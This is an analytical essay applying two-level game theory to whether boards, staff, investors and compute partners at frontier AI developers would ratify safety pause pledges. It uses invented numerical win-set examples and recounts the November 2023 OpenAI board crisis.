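# Two-level games and the internal approval of AI developers' safety pledges

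## What a two-level game is and how it applies to an AI developer

A two-level game is a negotiation in which each negotiator bargains with an outside party and also needs their own side to accept the result. For example, a union leader might agree with an employer on a draft contract that raises pay by 4 percent a year for three years. The draft does not bind anyone until the union's members vote to accept it. If they vote no, the leader has to go back to the employer, who now has reason to doubt that the members will accept the next deal.

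In the theory's terms, the talks with the employer are Level I, the argument among the members is Level II, and the members' acceptance is ratification. The employer's negotiator also has a Level II, the argument among directors, plant managers and shareholders, which usually happens in private.

The same structure appears when the chief executive of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) promises rivals, a government or the public that the company will pause or slow down. Engineers, directors, investors and the owners of data centres then have to carry out the promise, or at least tolerate it.

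### Where the idea comes from

Scholars of bargaining paid little attention to its inside half until 1965, when Richard Walton and Robert McKersie published *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*. McKersie had wanted to sit in on the internal meetings of the United Automobile Workers while the union was negotiating with the International Harvester Company. As Walsh recounts in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, his contact at the union refused but agreed to brief him after each meeting. Those briefings, together with interviews on the company's side, produced one of the four "sub-processes" into which the book divides any negotiation: intraorganizational bargaining, the negotiation that each side conducts with itself. (The other three are splitting a fixed gain, finding a larger one, and managing how the two sides feel about each other.)

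Walton and McKersie held that organisations "usually lack internal consensus" about their goals (quoted in Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015, *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*). They wrote that insiders disagree about the priority of each objective, the least they should accept, and the kind of relationship they want with the other party. People at an AI developer considering a pause could disagree about how much revenue to give up for safety, what rivals would have to do in return, and whether to cooperate with rivals at all.

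The book also distinguishes two kinds of conflict a negotiator can face among the members they represent. In a "boundary" conflict, the members want the same thing, such as higher pay, but disagree about how far to risk a strike for it. In a "factional" conflict, they want different things, so a term that wins over one group loses another. A pledge to pause looks factional, because some employees might think six months is too short while some investors think it is too long. A chief executive cannot satisfy both simply by winning more concessions from rivals.

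In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) applied the idea to relations between governments. He argued that the people at the top of a government disagree on nearly every important issue, so much of the existing literature was wrong to treat a state as one actor with one interest. He proposed writing "the state, they" instead. He cited Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who worked in a tradition that assumed unified states but found top decision-makers divided in half of the crises they studied. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said he spent as much time negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments. Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where governments adopted policies that only a minority inside each of them had favoured.

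### Ratification and the win-set

Putnam defines Level I as the bargaining between negotiators that leads to a tentative agreement, and Level II as the separate discussions within each group of constituents about whether to ratify it. He splits the process into two stages for convenience and says that real negotiations do not run in that order. Negotiators consult their own side beforehand, try out early versions, and drop proposals they expect their side to reject. The prospect of refusal can end a deal before anyone formally considers it. His example is the arms-for-hostages deal that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted, which collapsed as soon as it became public.

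Putnam deliberately defines ratification broadly. It covers any decision process at Level II, formal or informal, that is needed for the inside group to endorse an agreement or put it into effect. Putting it into effect is the part that matters most for companies. Suppose a government in debt agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the country's labour unions then withhold the cooperation the programme depends on. Under Putnam's definition, ratification has failed even though the unions had no vote on the agreement. A government that expects this will bargain differently with the IMF from the start. Ratification also need not be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty, under the prevailing reading of the constitution.

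A ratifier is any internal group whose refusal can stop a pledge from being made or kept. To add up the weight of such groups, Putnam assumes that different forms of political power can be converted into a common measure. This is harmless for a parliament, where votes are already that measure, but it is a strong assumption for a company, where nobody has a way to weigh twenty resignations against one unhappy investor.

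The theory's one formal rule is that both sides must ratify the identical agreement, so insiders can only accept or reject it as it stands. If the union members approve the contract but strike out a clause, they have in effect rejected it, and the leader must reopen the talks unless the employer agrees to the change. Insiders therefore compare the deal with the no-agreement outcome, meaning whatever they expect to happen without a deal, rather than with the better contract they would have written themselves. Putnam quotes Lynn Martin, a member of Congress who disliked parts of the 1986 tax reform bill but supported it because the alternative was "the death of tax reform".

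This rule gives the theory its central term, the win-set. A group's win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary support inside the group if put to a simple yes or no. Say the union's members would approve any raise of 3 percent or more, and the employer's board any raise up to 5 percent. Every contract with a raise between 3 and 5 percent lies in both win-sets, and the negotiators can settle on any of them. If the members would refuse anything below 6 percent, no contract lies in both win-sets, however much goodwill there is between the two negotiators.

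### The parts of the theory in an AI company

These definitions don't require either party to be a state. Putnam's scenario opens with negotiators representing "two organizations", and his examples include labour and management, party leaders in a coalition, and a finance minister facing an IMF team. That wording allows the theory to be applied to AI companies, but doesn't show that it works there. Researchers have mostly applied it to diplomacy, as in the case studies of international negotiation in UC Press' *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, so the mapping below is an inference from the definitions.

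The chief executive is the negotiator, and the other parties are rival developers and governments. Both kinds of talks have taken place. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed with the Trump administration to share early versions of their models for testing before release (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

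Level II consists of the board, the staff, the investors and the computing partners, which supply chips and data-centre capacity. A pause needs something from each of these four groups, as described below. The essay *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies* also lists customers and insurers. They can make a decision more expensive, but a pause does not ordinarily need their cooperation.

| Level II group | What a pause needs from it | How it could refuse |
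|---|---|---|
| Board | Backing for the chief executive while rivals gain ground | Overrule or replace the chief executive |
| Staff | Stopping the work, or moving to other work | Continue under another project name; resign; join a rival |
| Investors | Patience with later or lower revenue | Withhold new money; sell; press for new leadership |
| Computing partners | Flexibility over capacity the company has reserved | Insist on the contract; offer the capacity to a rival |

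Only the board is likely to hold anything like a vote. The other groups are more like the unions in the debtor country, which could cause an agreement to fail even though nobody had asked them to approve it.

Computing partners, such as chip suppliers and data-centre owners, are separate companies, but they belong at Level II because they have to help keep the pledge, whereas a rival receives it. A partner that supplies several developers can be part of more than one company's internal game at once. Putnam noticed the same thing in negotiations over mining concessions, where one multinational corporation might privately advise both the home government and the host government.

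Some developers have more than one layer of insiders. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so a promise by its head would need acceptance both within the laboratory and from the parent company. Putnam describes similar layers in farm-trade talks between the United States and the European Community. Any change to the Community's farm policy needed the unanimous consent of the member governments, and each government needed support at home.

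### Where the fit is loose

Unlike a union contract, which two parties sign, many of AI companies' pledges have no counterparty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares policies that twelve companies issued separately, including their conditions for halting a model's deployment. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but they made parallel endorsements, with no common text for insiders at any of them to accept or reject.

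The yes-or-no rule depends on there being another party to the agreement. A company that made its pledge alone can amend it without anyone else's consent, so its insiders can bargain over the wording both before and after the announcement. This probably makes such pledges easier to get approved internally and easier to weaken later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about a temporary slowdown at Anthropic. He called the slowdown a good first step but wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify across the whole industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

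How much of the theory applies therefore depends on the pledge. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, sets out three steps that illustrate this. In the first, Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company, so only the part of the theory about internal approval applies. The second, a shared limit on the rate of progress, would be a full two-level game because companies in democratic countries would have to coordinate, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third would need governments to deal with each other. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Only the internal part of the theory applies to that delay too, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's new measures "voluntary and unilateral".

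A conditional pledge, a promise to pause or slow down only if named others do the same, falls in between. Anthropic floated something close to one earlier in 2026. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. The condition brings back a counterparty, and it also makes the pledge easy to approve, because insiders who expect the condition never to be met give up nothing by agreeing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call to slow down was genuine, and easy approval inside the company would not show whether he was right.

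**Company insiders can leave.** An engineer who dislikes a company's policy can take a job elsewhere, while citizens who dislike a treaty mostly stay and keep voting and protesting. Leaving can be a form of protest. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the chief executives' agreement in September came after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Leaving can also work against a pause. If the engineers most opposed to slowing down join a rival that has not slowed, they speed up that rival even though their former company has kept its promise.

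Exit also changes who is left to ratify. A pledge that most of the staff would have rejected in the spring may be acceptable by the autumn because the objectors have left, even if nobody has changed their mind. A policy can also lose support when its champion leaves. Lipsky and colleagues describe a federal agency where the deputy counsel had introduced new methods for settling workplace disputes. She left after a turf battle with line managers, and the agency's commitment to the methods weakened. Hiring has similar effects. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. Diplomacy has no close equivalent, because few governments have to compete for the people who ratify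 their treaties.

**A government negotiating with a developer has its own Level II.** Putnam's model allows for this, because it gives both sides insiders. The American government in 2026 contained officials with different priorities, which is easy to miss when an analysis describes only the company in detail. A centre in the Commerce Department was to lead the testing of models under the agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In September Huamani and Chan listed, among the obstacles to a slowdown, pushback from President Trump and the White House's unwillingness to lose the country's lead over China. These positions are compatible, since testing a model does not slow the development of its successor. Even so, one group of officials may reject an understanding that a developer has reached with another. If a promise depends on new legislation, Congress must ratify it too.

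A government also differs from a rival in that it can legislate when talks fail. A law binds the company whether or not its insiders would have ratified the same terms as a deal. The insiders can then only lobby, litigate or leave.

Insiders can also approach the government directly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were addressing the other party to the negotiation without going through their own chief executives. Putnam's basic model leaves out most such contacts, which he acknowledges is a considerable simplification.

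### What a model of the company as one player leaves out

Formal models of the AI race usually treat each developer as a single decision-maker. *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* summarises a 2025 model by Tan, which develops an earlier framework by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Tan's model is a preemption game, in which moving first brings an advantage. Each player owns an asset whose value changes randomly over time, and safety depends on how long the player spends on research. A model like this is well suited to studying whether a company would gain by breaking a promise.

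A model in which the same player makes and carries out a promise cannot represent a chief executive who wants to keep the promise but is unable to. Cheating and failed ratification are different problems, even when the broken promise looks the same from outside.

A single-player model also fixes what the company wants before the game begins. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, describes every company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Senior people at companies that were racing therefore asked for the means to slow the race, and it is hard to say whether their companies preferred to race or to slow down. If part of a company's leadership already wants to slow down, an offer from a rival could strengthen that part against the rest. A model with one set of preferences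 per company can't represent this effect and would show only that the company's preferences had changed.

The simpler model, which treats the company as one player, is still better when insiders broadly agree or when the chief executive can override them. Snyder and Diesing found no split at the top in half of the crises they counted. The two-level account also requires knowing things that outsiders seldom know, namely what the board would tolerate, how many engineers would resign, and what the contracts for computing capacity allow. By Putnam's account, even the governments at Bonn, which had embassies to help them, were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. People who try to infer a private company's internal politics from its public statements will probably do worse.

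## How to work out which pause pledges insiders would accept

Anyone who knew what each group inside the company would gain and lose from a pause could calculate which pledges the company would ratify. Outsiders don't know this, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works and which changes would matter most. Putnam gave no formula for a group's preferences, so the example uses a simple one with a plausible shape.

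Suppose a pause lasts d weeks, and a group values it at

a·d − c·d²

where a is what the group gains from each week and c sets how fast the costs build up. The gain might be time to fix safety problems, or a lower chance of an accident that ruins the company. The cost term has a square in it because long pauses do more damage per week than short ones. In the first week engineers can catch up on other work, but by the twentieth some customers have signed with a rival. No agreement counts as zero, so the group accepts any pause whose value is zero or more. Dividing a·d − c·d² ≥ 0 by d gives d ≤ a/c, so a/c is the longest pause the group would accept.

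For investors, let a = 4. If rivals match the pause, c = 0.5 and investors accept a pause of up to 4/0.5 = 8 weeks. If rivals keep training, each week of the pause costs investors more, so c = 1 and they accept at most 4 weeks.

The longest pause a group would accept is twice as long as the one it would choose. When rivals match the pause, its value to investors peaks at 8 for a 4-week pause and falls to zero at 8 weeks. If the only choices were a 7-week pause or none, they would accept the 7 weeks, which are worth 3.5 to them. A poll asking insiders how long a pause should last would therefore underestimate what they would ratify.

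### Combining the groups

The same calculation for all four inside groups, with rivals matching, could look like this:

| Group | a | c | Fixed cost | Pauses it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 to 16 weeks |
| Board | 2.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 to 20 weeks |
| Investors | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 8 weeks |
| Computing partner | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 10 weeks |

Announcing any pause, however short, brings disruption and awkward questions, which the board counts as a fixed loss of 4. It values a pause of d weeks at 2.2d − 0.1d² − 4, which is zero at 2 weeks and again at 20, so it would reject a pause of a few days.

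If all four groups must agree, the company's win-set is the range they all accept, 2 to 8 weeks. If a government insists on at least 6 weeks because its testers need that long, the possible deals are 6 to 8 weeks. But if the government cannot get rivals to match the pause, the investors' limit drops to 4 weeks and the company's win-set shrinks to 2 to 4. No deal is then possible, even though the other three groups would all accept 10 weeks.

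When every group has a veto, only the tightest limit matters. The win-set would stay the same if staff would accept 30 weeks instead of 16, but if the investors' limit fell from 8 weeks to 5, no deal with the government would be possible. So the July 2026 statement by more than a thousand employees is weak evidence that any of their companies could ratify a pause, unless staff are the group most likely to refuse one.

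A real pledge also specifies more than how many weeks a pause lasts. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the other frontier developers all pause. They would stop developing and deploying similar models, stop publishing related research, and restrict access to similar models already on the market. These measures would probably hurt different insiders. A halt in training leaves a computing partner with idle chips, while a halt in releases costs investors sales.

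That difference makes trades possible. Suppose the investors accept a package if the weeks without training plus three times the weeks without releases come to 12 or less. The computing partner accepts if twice the weeks without training plus the weeks without releases come to 16 or less. A government that wants eight weeks in total could get six without training and two without releases, which the investors count as 12 and the partner as 14. It could not get four of each, because the investors would count that as 16.

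Putnam points out that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea talks, the American Defense Department felt most strongly about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If each group sets the position on its own issue, the other side will almost certainly find the resulting package unacceptable. A chief executive who let the sales team write the terms on releases and the research team write the terms on training would have the same problem.

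### What no agreement would cost

Putnam says the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and possible coalitions of the insiders, the institutions through which they ratify, and the strategies of the negotiators. His first claim about preferences is that the less insiders would lose from no agreement, the smaller the win-set.

So far the investors have valued having no agreement at 0, and have accepted pauses of 0 to 8 weeks. If they instead expect to do well without an agreement, and value that outcome at 6, they accept a pause only if 4d − 0.5d² is at least 6, which holds from 2 to 6 weeks. If they valued having no agreement at more than 8, they would reject every pause, because even their favourite one is worth only 8. If they expected to lose 10 without an agreement, they would accept pauses of up to 10 weeks.

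Fear of an accident makes having no agreement look worse, so on its own it enlarges the win-set. If insiders think their own next model is dangerous, even a pause without rivals protects them, but it gains them little if they think a rival is more likely to cause the accident. In that second case, a in the formula might fall from 4 to 2 while c stays at 1, and the investors would accept only 2 weeks of an unmatched pause.

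Fear of losing the race can shrink or widen the win-set. In an unmatched pause it raises c, because rivals pull further ahead each week, and the win-set shrinks. A matched pause stops the rivals too. Insiders who think a rival is about to overtake them may then expect to lose a lot without an agreement and welcome a deal that halts everyone, while those who think they are winning will expect to lose little without one. Two companies with the same worries about accidents could therefore have quite different win-sets, and their positions could reverse when one of them releases a better model. This is an inference from the theory, and it depends on insiders believing that the rivals really would stop.

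People inside the same organisation also stand to lose different amounts if there is no agreement. Putnam expects families with two wages to be readier to strike than families with one, and small-town barbers to be more isolationist than international bankers. An engineer who could easily get a job at a rival loses little if the company falls behind. An investor with a large stake in one developer loses a lot, while one with shares in several loses less.

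Putnam adds that some insiders support or oppose agreements in general, almost regardless of the terms. He expects more of this general support in small, dependent countries than in self-sufficient ones like the United States, so he expects self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. A developer with its own chips and plenty of cash would be the closest equivalent in AI to a self-sufficient country. If the comparison holds, it should be harder to bring into a shared pause than a developer that depends on partners.

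### When insiders want opposite things

In the example so far, every group would put up with a moderate pause, and they differ mainly over how long it can last. Such disputes resemble Walton and McKersie's boundary conflicts, which Putnam calls homogeneous. The negotiator can then simply seek as many concessions as possible from the other side. If a chief executive persuades rivals to accept stricter inspection of their own pauses, nobody on the chief executive's side will complain that the rivals gave up too much.

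That rule fails when insiders want opposite things, as in a factional conflict. Some Americans opposed the Versailles Treaty of 1919 because they thought it too harsh on Germany, others because they thought it too lenient. In such disputes, a negotiator may find allies among the other side's insiders. Putnam suggests that German unions might welcome foreign pressure on their government to spend more. Similarly, safety researchers at one developer might welcome a rival's demand that their company slow down.

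Putnam gives a small example in which a divided side can accept more deals than a united one. The same applies to a company where some people want faster releases and others want more safety work.

Suppose two agreements are on offer. Under a release pact, all the developers adopt the same safety tests, and any model that passes goes on sale at once. Under a safety pact, all of them hold back their next models while their researchers do more safety work. The people who ratify rank the options as follows:

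| Share of votes | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | Release pact | No agreement | Safety pact |
| 45 percent | Safety pact | No agreement | Release pact |
| 10 percent | Safety pact | Release pact | No agreement |

The release pact beats no agreement 55 to 45, because the last group votes for it along with the release camp. The safety pact also beats no agreement 55 to 45, so both are in the win-set, even though the safety pact would beat the release pact in a direct vote between the two.

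In a more united company, 90 percent might hold the release camp's view, while the same 10 percent would accept either pact. Everyone would vote for the release pact, but only 10 percent would vote for the safety pact. A government that wanted the safety pact could get it from the divided company but not from the united one.

The example also shows the risk of choosing a pact inside the company before the talks. If the divided company voted between the two pacts, the safety pact would win, and the chief executive might enter the talks with orders to accept nothing else. If the rivals would agree only to the release pact, the talks would fail, even though a majority inside the company would have ratified that pact.

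The result depends on majority rule and on the flexible 10 percent, who would rather accept either pact than have no agreement. If ratification needed two thirds of the votes, neither pact would pass in the divided company, though the release pact would still pass in the united one. If both camps could block a pact by refusing to do the work, the divided company could not accept any pact. A board can decide by majority, but a company still needs its safety researchers to keep working after they lose a vote 55 to 45. So Putnam's example probably applies better to divided boards than to divided workforces.

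Publicity can change who takes part in the decision. Putnam thinks it often brings in people who worry less about failing to reach an agreement, which shrinks the win-set, and he gives this as one reason diplomats value secrecy. President Wilson hoped publicity would help when he toured the country in 1919 to rally the public behind the Versailles Treaty, but the Senate rejected it. In an AI company, publicity could either shrink or widen the win-set, because the employees it draws in may be more afraid of a race than the managers who were handling the matter quietly.

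### Who has to agree

Institutions determine whose limits count. A two-thirds voting rule will almost always produce a smaller win-set than a simple majority. The United States Senate uses the two-thirds rule for treaties, so 34 of its 100 members can block one.

The table below shows how much difference the rule can make at the invented company. Every group's preferences and the government's demand for at least 6 weeks stay the same, and only the rule changes.

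| Who must agree | Deals if rivals match | Deals if rivals do not match |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 6 to 8 weeks | None |
| Any three of the four | 6 to 10 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Board and staff only | 6 to 16 weeks | 6 to 16 weeks |

The last column makes the generous assumption that only the investors mind whether rivals match the pause. Still, the comparison shows that the need for rivals to join can depend on who has a veto, since the investors' fear of falling behind does not matter if they cannot block the pause.

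Informal habits count as institutions too. Putnam notes that the Japanese preference for broad consensus before acting makes Japan's win-set smaller, while strong discipline in a governing party makes a country's win-set larger. Similarly, a founder with controlling shares needs fewer people's consent than a chief executive whom the board can replace, so the founder should be able to ratify a wider range of pledges. For the same reason, the founder can less easily tell a rival that insiders would never accept a bad deal.

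Voting rules also affect how good a deal each side gets. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that divide a fixed gain, each with its own internal approval threshold. In their model, a group's total share rises with its threshold and does not depend on its size. A developer that needs three quarters of its directors to approve a pledge might then get better terms than one that needs half. However, the gain in the model is fixed, while a pause may create or destroy value as well as divide it.

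Institutions can also make a yes-or-no vote more reliable. After Congress refused to ratify part of an earlier trade deal, the American government changed its procedures in 1974 to guarantee a yes-or-no vote on the final text. It balanced this with committees that kept industry in touch with the negotiators, so that interest groups saw what their demands would lead to. A developer could copy this by including staff representatives in the talks and having the board promise to vote on the result without amending it.

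### What the negotiators do

Each negotiator wants the other side's win-set to be as large as possible, but has mixed feelings about their own, because a larger one makes a deal easier to approve but can lead to worse terms.

Tactics that help a negotiator with the other side can cause trouble with their own side, and vice versa. A union leader who holds a strike vote shows the employer that the members are serious, but the members may then refuse any compromise. A chief executive who tells staff for a year that rivals are reckless may have trouble getting them to trust a pact with those rivals. If the executive instead prepares staff for a compromise, rivals who hear about it will expect concessions.

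A leader's personal standing helps win insiders' approval. Walton and McKersie quote United Auto Workers members who did not understand or agree with a profit-sharing plan but would go along with it because their leader, Walter Reuther, wanted it. In the formula, such trust might raise a or lower c for every group at once.

The calculation so far leaves out the chief executive's own views. Putnam also leaves out the negotiator's views at first, then adds them because a negotiator can refuse a deal that insiders would approve. By his account, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which the other main signatories could have accepted, but Wilson refused. In the invented company, a chief executive who personally would not go beyond 5 weeks would block the deal with the government, even though all four groups would accept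 6 to 8 weeks.

Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, gives separate win-sets to the negotiator and the people the negotiator answers to. If only the negotiator's win-set overlaps with what the other side will accept, Roesch expects the negotiator to try to bypass those people. Roesch applies this approach to American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear weapons from 1994 to 2008, and traces the fate of several agreements to shifts in what those people would accept. An AI company's chief executive could sign a pledge that the board would never have approved, and hope to persuade the board later.

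### What later models added about uncertainty

Putnam points out in a footnote that if negotiators knew every group's limits, they would never sign something that insiders would refuse. Much of the formal work after him is about what happens when somebody doesn't know those limits, and the outcome depends on who that is.

Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, modeled two negotiators who divide a fixed gain, each caring only about their own side's share. If only the foreign side lacks information, the need for ratification may or may not help the home negotiator, but it doesn't make ratification difficult. If information is incomplete at home, ratification can fail, though a negotiator who needs approval may still do better on average than one who doesn't.

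*Uncertainty and Ratification Failure* (Kibris, 2010) describes that model as one in which the ratifiers lack information, because they may not know what the negotiators want. At the invented company, this could block a good pause. Suppose the chief executive knows that rivals will match a six-week pause, but the investors think the chance is only even. The average value of c is then 0.75 for the investors, so they accept at most 4/0.75, or about 5.3 weeks. They refuse six weeks, although they would accept up to eight if they knew what the chief executive knows. They would approve six weeks only if they thought matching was at least two-thirds likely.

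Better information for the ratifiers can fix this. Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, found that cooperation becomes more likely when lobby groups inform Congress about a treaty it must ratify. For a pause, the equivalent might be an outside evaluator who tells investors whether rivals have really stopped training. If the evaluator's report raised the investors' estimate of the chance that rivals had stopped from 50% to 75%, they would approve the six-week pause.

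The negotiator, too, may not know what their own side will approve. Milner and Rosendorff's *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997) models an executive who bargains with a foreign country over trade protection and then needs a legislature to approve the deal. It predicts the deal using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. Without an election, a more hostile legislature helps the executive win concessions, as long as it is not too hostile. With an election before ratification, the executive cannot be sure what the new legislature will want. Greater disagreement between executive and legislature then makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country.

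This is consistent with Putnam's 45/45/10 example, because the division there is among the people who ratify, while in Milner and Rosendorff's model it is between them and the negotiator. Butler (2004) objected in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table* that Milner and Rosendorff's method rules out some compromise that real bargaining should produce, so the exact terms it predicts are less reliable than the general warning.

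A funding round, a new board or a wave of resignations could change what insiders will accept between the announcement of a pledge and the start of the pause, as an election can in a country. Suppose the chief executive pledges a seven-week pause when the investors would accept up to eight weeks. If the company then brings in new investors whose limit is equally likely to be six or eight weeks, the pledge has an even chance of failing, so a cautious chief executive would have pledged only six.

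Asking the insiders beforehand may not work, as Kibris shows. In her model, the executive doesn't know what the ratifier will accept, and the ratifier can send messages but has reasons to mislead. Under some conditions, the messages carry no information. Investors who would accept a pause of up to eight weeks have the same incentive to mislead. They would prefer four weeks, so they gain by saying that they could never accept more than five. The chief executive knows this and discounts what they say, and may do so even when it is true.

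Kibris also describes an early vote that proved misleading. In February 2003 the Turkish parliament let American teams prepare ports and airports for a large deployment of troops, and both governments took this as a good sign. On 1 March parliament rejected the deployment, with ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers already waiting off the coast. Staff who approve a committee to study pausing may likewise refuse to stop a training run. Kibris's nearest business example is a merger, where executives negotiate terms that their shareholders must approve. She notes that the deal between Hewlett-Packard and Compaq almost failed because some important shareholders disliked it.

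Most of these models give only one side insiders to satisfy, but *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) gives them to both, which is closer to the position of two rival developers. If one side's insiders are very demanding and the other's are only slightly or moderately so, the first side gets a better deal, and the other a worse one, than if neither had insiders to satisfy. But when information is incomplete, the advantage can reverse. In one equilibrium (a pattern of play in which nobody gains by changing course), agreement comes late and both sides end up worse off. Delay would be especially harmful in talks about a pause, because both companies would presumably go on training while they negotiated.

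Most of this work shares a weakness with the formula above: it assumes that insiders simply compare the deal with no agreement. In Humphreys's model in *Strategic Ratification*, a refusal sends the negotiators back to the table, so a ratifier can turn down an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. Ratifiers therefore affect the outcome even when they would prefer any deal to none, whereas earlier models found that they made no difference in that case. More patient ratifiers have more effect.

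An eight-week pause is worth zero to the investors, the same as no deal. If they think that refusing it gives them an even chance of either a six-week offer, worth 6, or no deal, then refusing is worth 3. They will now accept only pauses worth at least 3, so their limit drops from 8 weeks to about 7.2. If they were sure of getting the six-week offer, they would refuse any longer pause, including a seven-week pause that the chief executive had already promised, even though they preferred it to no deal.

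## Staff as a group that can refuse a pledge

Real employees mostly refuse a decision by resigning, joining a rival, declining to do the work, leaking, or organising in public. The example of the invented company simplified this by treating staff as if they could veto a pledge in a vote.

Staff can resist some decisions in these ways more easily than others. A strike can hold up a product release or a military contract because both need staff to work. It can't hold up a pause in the same way, because during a pause the company wants the work to stop. Engineers who object to a pause could carry on training in secret, leave for a company that hasn't paused, or refuse to do the safety work that the pause was meant to make time for. Refusing the safety work would leave the company with all the drawbacks of stopping and few of the benefits.

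### Which staff are hard to replace

A threat to resign works as a veto only if the company can't carry on without the people making it. The essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who matter most are those who make frontier models more capable. They can rally the rest of the workforce because they tend to have the highest status and long track records, while most product employees joined recently. They also know things that would speed up a rival. A pause would interrupt their work the most, whereas one commenter on the essay pointed out that the people who keep servers running or clean data would hardly notice it.

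Another commenter guessed that fewer than a few thousand people worldwide had ever been able to experiment on large clusters of AI chips. That scarcity gives them leverage, but the commenter said it would last only until tens of thousands of newcomers learned the work.

Who signs a staff letter matters more than how many people sign it. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and its training runs depend on 100 of them. If 100 people resign, evenly across departments, the training team loses 10 and probably copes. If all 100 come from the training team, the runs stop.

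### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

The clearest case of staff overturning a decision began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The other directors had asked Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow board member, to document problems with Altman's leadership. In his report, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment bad for developing AI safely. The board relied partly on this report when it voted 4–0 to fire Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he quit that evening.

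Talks over the weekend failed, and on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had already done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the workforce. That work was done within 24 hours of the firing, according to The American Bazaar's report on testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

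On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Later counts ranged from 738 to 745, or about 96 percent of the staff. The signatories wrote that they would leave "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces these demands and the signatories' statement that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed while still on the board. Fortune (2023) reported that the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined it.

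Many employees were also waiting to sell shares. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy stock at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put the deal in doubt, as Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. If employees had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though other shareholders could also sell and the holdings were surely unequal.

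At first the board held firm, ready to test whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), even as someone at a venture fund invested in OpenAI warned of legal action within a day. Late on Tuesday it gave in and brought Altman back. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* notes that three of the four directors who had approved the firing resigned. The share sale was set to go ahead again the same night, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

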